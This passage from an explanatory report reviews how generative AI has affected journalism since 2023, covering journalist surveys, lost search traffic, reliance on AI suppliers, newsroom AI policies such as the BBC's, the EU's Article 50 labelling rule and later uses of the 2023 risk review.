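Many researchers had hoped for the first outcome. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 223 publications and found that journalists feared for their jobs but also saw a chance to escape routine work. Much of the optimism was theoretical, since few newsrooms had used generative AI widely by then.

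*AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a later Reuters Institute survey, found no sign of that escape. It covered a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56% used AI at work at least once a week, and 16% had never used it for journalism. The most common uses were modest, such as transcription or captions, which 49% used it for at least monthly. Only 10% used it that often for first drafts of articles. The survey counted older forms of automation as AI, so these figures overstate the use of generative AI.

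Journalists who often used AI were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Those who did not use AI at all were the most satisfied with their time for complex and creative work. AI may create routine work, such as writing prompts and checking output, which would support the "factory line" prediction. But journalists with dull jobs may also be more likely to turn to AI for help. Each journalist took the survey only once, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

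Most respondents (62%) saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and only 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. The most senior journalists, who make long-term decisions for their organisations and so have the most power over how newsrooms use AI, were more hopeful. Even so, 53% of them saw a large threat and 34% a large opportunity. Only 32% of all respondents said their main outlet offered AI training, which suggests that many employers had done little to manage the change.

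These answers do not measure job losses. A journalist can fear for the profession and keep a job, or lose one because advertising revenue fell. Measuring job losses from AI would require several years of figures on entry-level hiring and some way to separate AI's effect from that of newsrooms' other financial troubles, which were already causing closures in 2023. At Norway's TV2, AI had a different effect from the one Jones and colleagues feared. The intern who made the election quiz took on work for which she had too little experience, rather than losing her job to the software.

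### Fewer visits and more dependence

Many news websites earn money from visitors through advertisements or subscriptions. Jones and colleagues warned that AI answers in search engines could break this business model by giving people the information they wanted without a visit to the source. Content farms could also use AI to publish cheap articles that competed for readers' attention. Reputable publishers might then shrink or close, with no equally reliable publisher to replace them.

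The first part of this prediction has some support. The Tow Center reports that by May 2025 many publishers were seeing sharp falls in visits from search engines, particularly Google, while ChatGPT and Perplexity sent them very few readers. It cites a February 2025 TollBit analysis, which found that AI search sent 95.7% less click-through traffic than traditional Google search. TollBit runs a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for content, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

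The Tow Center also cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 80% of consumers relied on AI summaries or search previews, without clicking through, at least 40% of the time. That result includes ordinary search previews, which long predate ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for all of the lost visits. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) likewise describe generative AI as slowing click-throughs to Australian news sites.

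Losing visitors hurts some publishers more than others. A site funded by advertising loses income when fewer people visit, while a newspaper with loyal subscribers has some protection. The BBC's domestic news depends mainly on the licence fee, so it may lose contact with its audience before it loses money. The UK Parliament report includes a more hopeful view from James Harding of Tortoise Media, who expected original journalism to become more valuable as the amount of recycled material grew. But the Lords committee feared a divided market in which wealthier outlets with licensing deals served a small, well-informed audience while most people got worse news.

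Publishers that lose visitors to AI companies may come to depend on licence payments from those companies, and that income could be temporary. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code led Google and Meta to pay news organisations from 2021, but in 2024 Meta decided to make no more deals.

Newsrooms may also depend on AI companies for their tools. Few organisations can afford to build a large model, and Jones and colleagues feared that these few would set prices and terms that small publishers could not negotiate. Once a newsroom has built its work around one product, it may find it too costly to switch, which is known as vendor lock-in. In the Reuters Institute survey, 57% of journalists said their main outlet used only outside companies' AI tools and 9% said it used only its own. Newsrooms that use a supplier's product may still be able to switch, and the Lords committee thought many smaller,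 probably open source, providers might emerge. At a July 2026 workshop, Brown University's Data Science Institute (2026) found "real appetite" among participants for AI from outside the biggest technology companies.

The Lords committee considered this concentration a problem for democracy as well as business. It argued that technology companies were starting to act as publishers when they summarised the news, yet the government planned to leave online intermediaries out of its updated media merger rules. The committee wanted them included so that regulators could consider their influence over the range of news people see.

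Large models need a lot of computing, which makes them expensive and gives them a large carbon and water footprint. Jones and colleagues warn that this footprint could conflict with news organisations' environmental commitments.

The rush to automate is one factor that makes the societal risks harder to control, as companies compete to release products before anyone has properly considered the risks. British newsrooms had not adopted AI as hastily by late 2024. Among journalists who knew how far their newsroom had integrated AI, 40% said it had not done so at all and 4% described the integration as extensive or full, although most expected it to increase.

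Software companies also build AI into products such as email and calendars, and any fault in the underlying model carries over to them. A newsroom may therefore use AI without having chosen to, and its managers may not know which tools need checking. A fifth of the journalists surveyed could not say how much their newsroom used AI.

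## The safeguards it names and how it has been used

Jones and colleagues give no list of recommendations, and they say in their introduction that the news industry does not yet know which safeguards it needs. They mention several safeguards in the entries on individual risks, usually in a sentence or two. Collecting these in one place makes them look more like a plan than the authors intended.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Who would act | How firmly the authors back it |
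|---|---|---|---|
| New editorial rules and processes | Publishing false material by accident | News organisations | Strongly, but without saying what the rules should contain |
| More fact-checking and better knowledge of AI | AI-generated material sent to newsrooms; careless use of tools | Managers and journalists | Strongly, but with no training plan |
| Independent checks on claims supplied by AI | Fabrication and missing sources | Journalists and editors | Strongly, for anything beyond accepted knowledge |
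| New checks on automated production | Defamation | News organisations | As a necessity for any newsroom that automates |
| Data protection checks before use | Privacy breaches | News organisations | As something they "will have to consider" |
| Selected training data and filters | Bias | AI companies | As options that many companies neglect |
| Tools trained on licensed material | Copyright claims | AI companies, and newsrooms as buyers | As one company's attempt |
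| Telling audiences about AI use | Loss of trust | News organisations | Unsettled, because best practice was unclear |
| Watermarks and provenance records | False material online | Not stated | Unsettled, because they might not work |

Of the safeguards, the authors most firmly recommend the newsroom's own checks. But checking can take more time than the tool saves, as happened in Bayerischer Rundfunk's trial. A reporter who asks a chatbot when a law took effect would have to confirm the date in the law itself or another reliable source, which the reporter could have consulted first.

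The licensed tool is Adobe Firefly, an image generator whose developer said it paid creators and used only legally obtained material. Such a tool may reduce the risk of a copyright claim, but it can still produce a convincing picture of something that never happened.

Jones and colleagues cite a few early disclosure policies. Wired had published ground rules, and the Financial Times had promised to tell readers if it used AI-augmented graphics or photographs. Nobody yet knew how audiences would respond to different kinds of label. Work had also begun on watermarks, which are signals in a file that let software recognise it as AI-made, and on provenance records, which show where a piece of news came from.

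The table's entries on editorial values, dependence on AI companies and environmental damage contain no safeguards. An editor who followed every suggestion in the table would still have no way to check whether a tool was impartial.

### Newsroom rules at the BBC and elsewhere

The BBC's guidance was stricter on accuracy than Jones and colleagues were. According to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, it told staff not to use generative AI for factual research or news stories, and an internal steering group would oversee the technology. Under such a ban, staff don't need to check a chatbot's facts, but they also lose any time it might have saved them.

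The BBC updated its guidance after several months of pilot tests, according to IBC, which runs a trade show for broadcasters. In one test, AI turned local radio football commentaries into live text, which journalists checked before publication. The BBC was also using AI to translate news for its language services, again with human checks. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the director of BBC Nations, said AI usually made the work faster but still needed human oversight.

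The updated guidance requires any use of AI in BBC content to be "transparent and clear to the audience", in a way that suits the context. Talfan Davies described a narrower practice, in which the BBC labels AI use if audiences might otherwise feel misled. His examples were the football commentaries and face-swapping to hide a contributor's identity. The reference to context allows this practice, but someone must still decide when a label is necessary. Outside producers must take that question to the BBC manager who commissioned the programme.

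At the BBC, staff make most such decisions themselves. James Fletcher, who leads its work on responsible AI, explains the approach in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), for which Ramaa Sharma, a former BBC executive, spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics. The Editorial Policy unit is in charge of the editorial principles, and Fletcher's team tries to make sure AI does not undermine them. Thousands of BBC employees make editorial decisions every day and go to a central team if they need help. Fletcher wants AI decisions to work the same way.

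This fits the review's account of how journalists learn editorial values, but it depends on staff recognising a problem. The intern at Norway's TV2 missed a loaded phrase in her quiz, so she would have had no reason to refer it to anyone.

It is hard to tell whether the review influenced the BBC's rules. The authors' project planned to help BBC policy teams write guidelines, but IBC links the update to the pilot tests and does not mention the review.

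Many newsrooms have much less support than the BBC's. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, examined 30 research papers for its *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026). In a late 2024 survey of 221 journalists in the Global South, about 80% said their newsrooms had no AI policy, though CNTI thinks that figure has almost certainly changed since.

Newsrooms that have AI policies tend to agree on the main principles of transparency about AI, human supervision of the tools and human checks on what they produce. Three of the reviewed papers covered 97 policies between them. Few policies explain how to put these principles into practice, and some permit "appropriate" uses without defining the word. Newspapers had the same trouble with photo retouching, when editors and photographers disagreed about what counted as "excessive".

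CNTI mainly criticises how newsroom policies handle tools from outside companies. Most policies deal with the output and pay little attention to the system that produced it, so they are poorly suited to catching subtle bias. For example, translation software may make doctors male and nurses female, and an editor who cannot read the original language could easily miss this. Few policies specify when a newsroom should rely on an outside tool.

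Jones and colleagues raised much of this in 2023, along with the risk of harsh contract terms. CNTI adds evidence about the contracts from a 2025 study by Piasecki and Helberger, who examined the terms of 16 AI tools and interviewed newsroom decision-makers. Most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. The review might lead an editor to read a contract before signing it, but that gives protection only until the developer changes the terms.

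A news organisation buying an AI tool can sometimes ask the supplier for extra safeguards. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, chose a supplier in Spain for its chatbot partly because European data protection standards would apply. It also negotiated regular automated testing by the supplier and runs its own tests every two weeks. But the supplier was the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish fact-checker that helped found Factchequeado, so a small newspaper dealing with Google or Microsoft could not expect the same treatment.

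A written policy also has little effect if staff do not use it. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, says journalists in Latin America often put their employers' information into personal AI accounts, some without meaningful data protection because they are free versions. She also points to the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months. She cites a more hopeful example in La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation that gave staff a chatbot to answer questions about when they may use AI.

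### The limits of human checking

Nearly all the newsrooms in Sharma's article still treat human oversight as their main protection, as Jones and colleagues did. Some now doubt that their editors can keep up. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, says that closely examining AI-assisted work is tiring her colleagues, and Scroll has limited how much of it they have to review.

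Tiredness is only part of the problem. Sharma cites a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three studies with 1,372 participants. Participants accepted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and using AI still made them more confident. These findings support the review's warning about automation bias, but Sharma does not say whether any participants were editors, whose job is to check other people's work.

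Some faults are almost impossible to see in a single article. Fletcher gives the example of translation software that overuses male pronouns, a pattern that is visible across 10,000 translated texts but not in one. A newsroom could therefore test a large sample of a tool's output, as well as having an editor read each piece. Jones and colleagues did not suggest this, but it would help with gradual partiality, their main concern about editorial values.

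### The EU's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated or AI-altered. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains what counts as human review or editorial control. A reviewer with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must exercise real control. Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough. The economics journalist's check of TV2's quiz seems to qualify.

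Under the EU rule, a newsroom can therefore publish an article drafted entirely by AI without a label, provided that someone has edited it properly. Jones and colleagues discussed checking and disclosure separately, as protections against different risks, whereas the rule lets checking replace disclosure. This rewards careful editing but doesn't help readers who want to know about AI use even when the article is accurate.

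The exception covers only text. Organisations must still label deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that people could mistake for the real thing. People must be able to see or hear the label without special software. Satire and fiction can use less intrusive disclosure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, 13 days before the rule took effect, which left news organisations little time to study the details. Media companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, may rely on their existing review procedures to claim the exception, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That spares them new paperwork,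 but the procedures have to work. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television and took part in the code's working groups, told Sharma she was sceptical because staff can easily skip the sources that an AI tool cites and end up with an almost finished article.

EU law also requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to make the marks as hard to remove as they can. It is too early to know how well the marks will survive in practice, so Jones and colleagues' doubt about watermarks remains.

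Raghu takes a different approach to provenance with News Atom, a system that attaches source and context information to individual sentences of a news story. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, is exploring whether News Atom could become a common standard. The system might help an editor trace a claim in an AI summary back to the original reporting, though knowing where a claim came from doesn't establish that it is true.

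### Who has used the 2023 review

The review has little documented use beyond its authors' own work. The clearest case is *NewsBench*, a technical paper on Chinese journalism in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a test of how well language models handle editorial tasks such as writing headlines, summarising articles and improving their style. They describe the review as "an exhaustive list of risks", although Jones and colleagues had said it was not comprehensive.

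They also used the review to help choose what to test, citing it as one of three publications for their six safety categories. They consulted working journalists as well. The categories are civil language, bias and discrimination, personal privacy, social harm, journalistic ethics and illegal activities. Ten journalism graduate students, supervised by a senior journalist, then wrote 1,267 test questions, including some meant to mislead the model into breaking the standards.

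The researchers tested eleven models. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 91% of the multiple-choice safety questions correctly, and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE Bot answered 89%. The weakest model scored 27%, about what guessing would produce with four options. These models are now well out of date, but the method is still of interest because it turned some of the review's concerns into questions with right and wrong answers. It only works for risks that appear in a model's text, so it cannot measure lost jobs or dependence on a supplier.

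There is little other evidence that the review has been used. The Journalist's Resource mentions it, but CNTI's briefing on newsroom policies does not list it in its references. There is no good evidence that editors consulted it when writing house rules, though citations may understate the use of a short practical guide because editors would have little reason to credit it. Several of the safeguards, such as checking facts before publication, were also normal practice in journalism long before 2023.

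### The follow-up report

The longer report by Bronwyn Jones and Vassilis Galanos, a lecturer in digital work at the University of Stirling, has received more political attention. They published it on 31 December 2024, after interviewing and surveying a range of experts. It covers the risks to journalism as an industry, an institution, a practice and a product, then the effects on the wider supply of information and on society.

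Their main finding is that generative AI is amplifying many problems journalism already had, including disrupted business models, bad business practices, unreliable information and unstable public trust. Signs of this idea appear in the 2023 review, which describes the news business as already struggling and warns that AI could deepen existing mistrust. However, the evidence is expert opinion, which cannot show how much of the damage is due to AI.

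If the experts are right, rules about AI within newsrooms can solve only part of the problem. Labelling articles correctly will not rescue a newspaper that was already losing advertising before ChatGPT. Galanos and Jones also found strong support for action by others, including demanding more transparency from AI companies, teaching journalists and the public new skills, setting new standards, and strengthening public policy and funding. By contrast, most of the safeguards in the 2023 review are steps a news organisation would take itself.

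UK ministers cited the follow-up report in at least three written answers to Parliament in 2025. In *Media* (Peacock, 2025), dated 11 March, Stephanie Peacock, a junior minister at the culture department, answered a question about AI's effect on print journalism and online media. She said the department had funded the BRAID programme, which produced the report. She repeated this on 18 July in *Artificial Intelligence* (Peacock, 2025), when an MP asked what she was doing about the sustainability and accuracy of news. Baroness Twycross gave a nearly identical answer about independent media on 23 July, in *Media* (Twycross, 2025).

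The ministers cited the report, along with meetings with publishers and broadcasters, as a sign that the government was taking publishers' concerns seriously. They did not describe its findings or promise to adopt the measures its experts wanted. In the July answers, the ministers promised a government report covering transparency in AI training, but they connected that work to the consultation on copyright. None of the three answers mentions the 2023 review.
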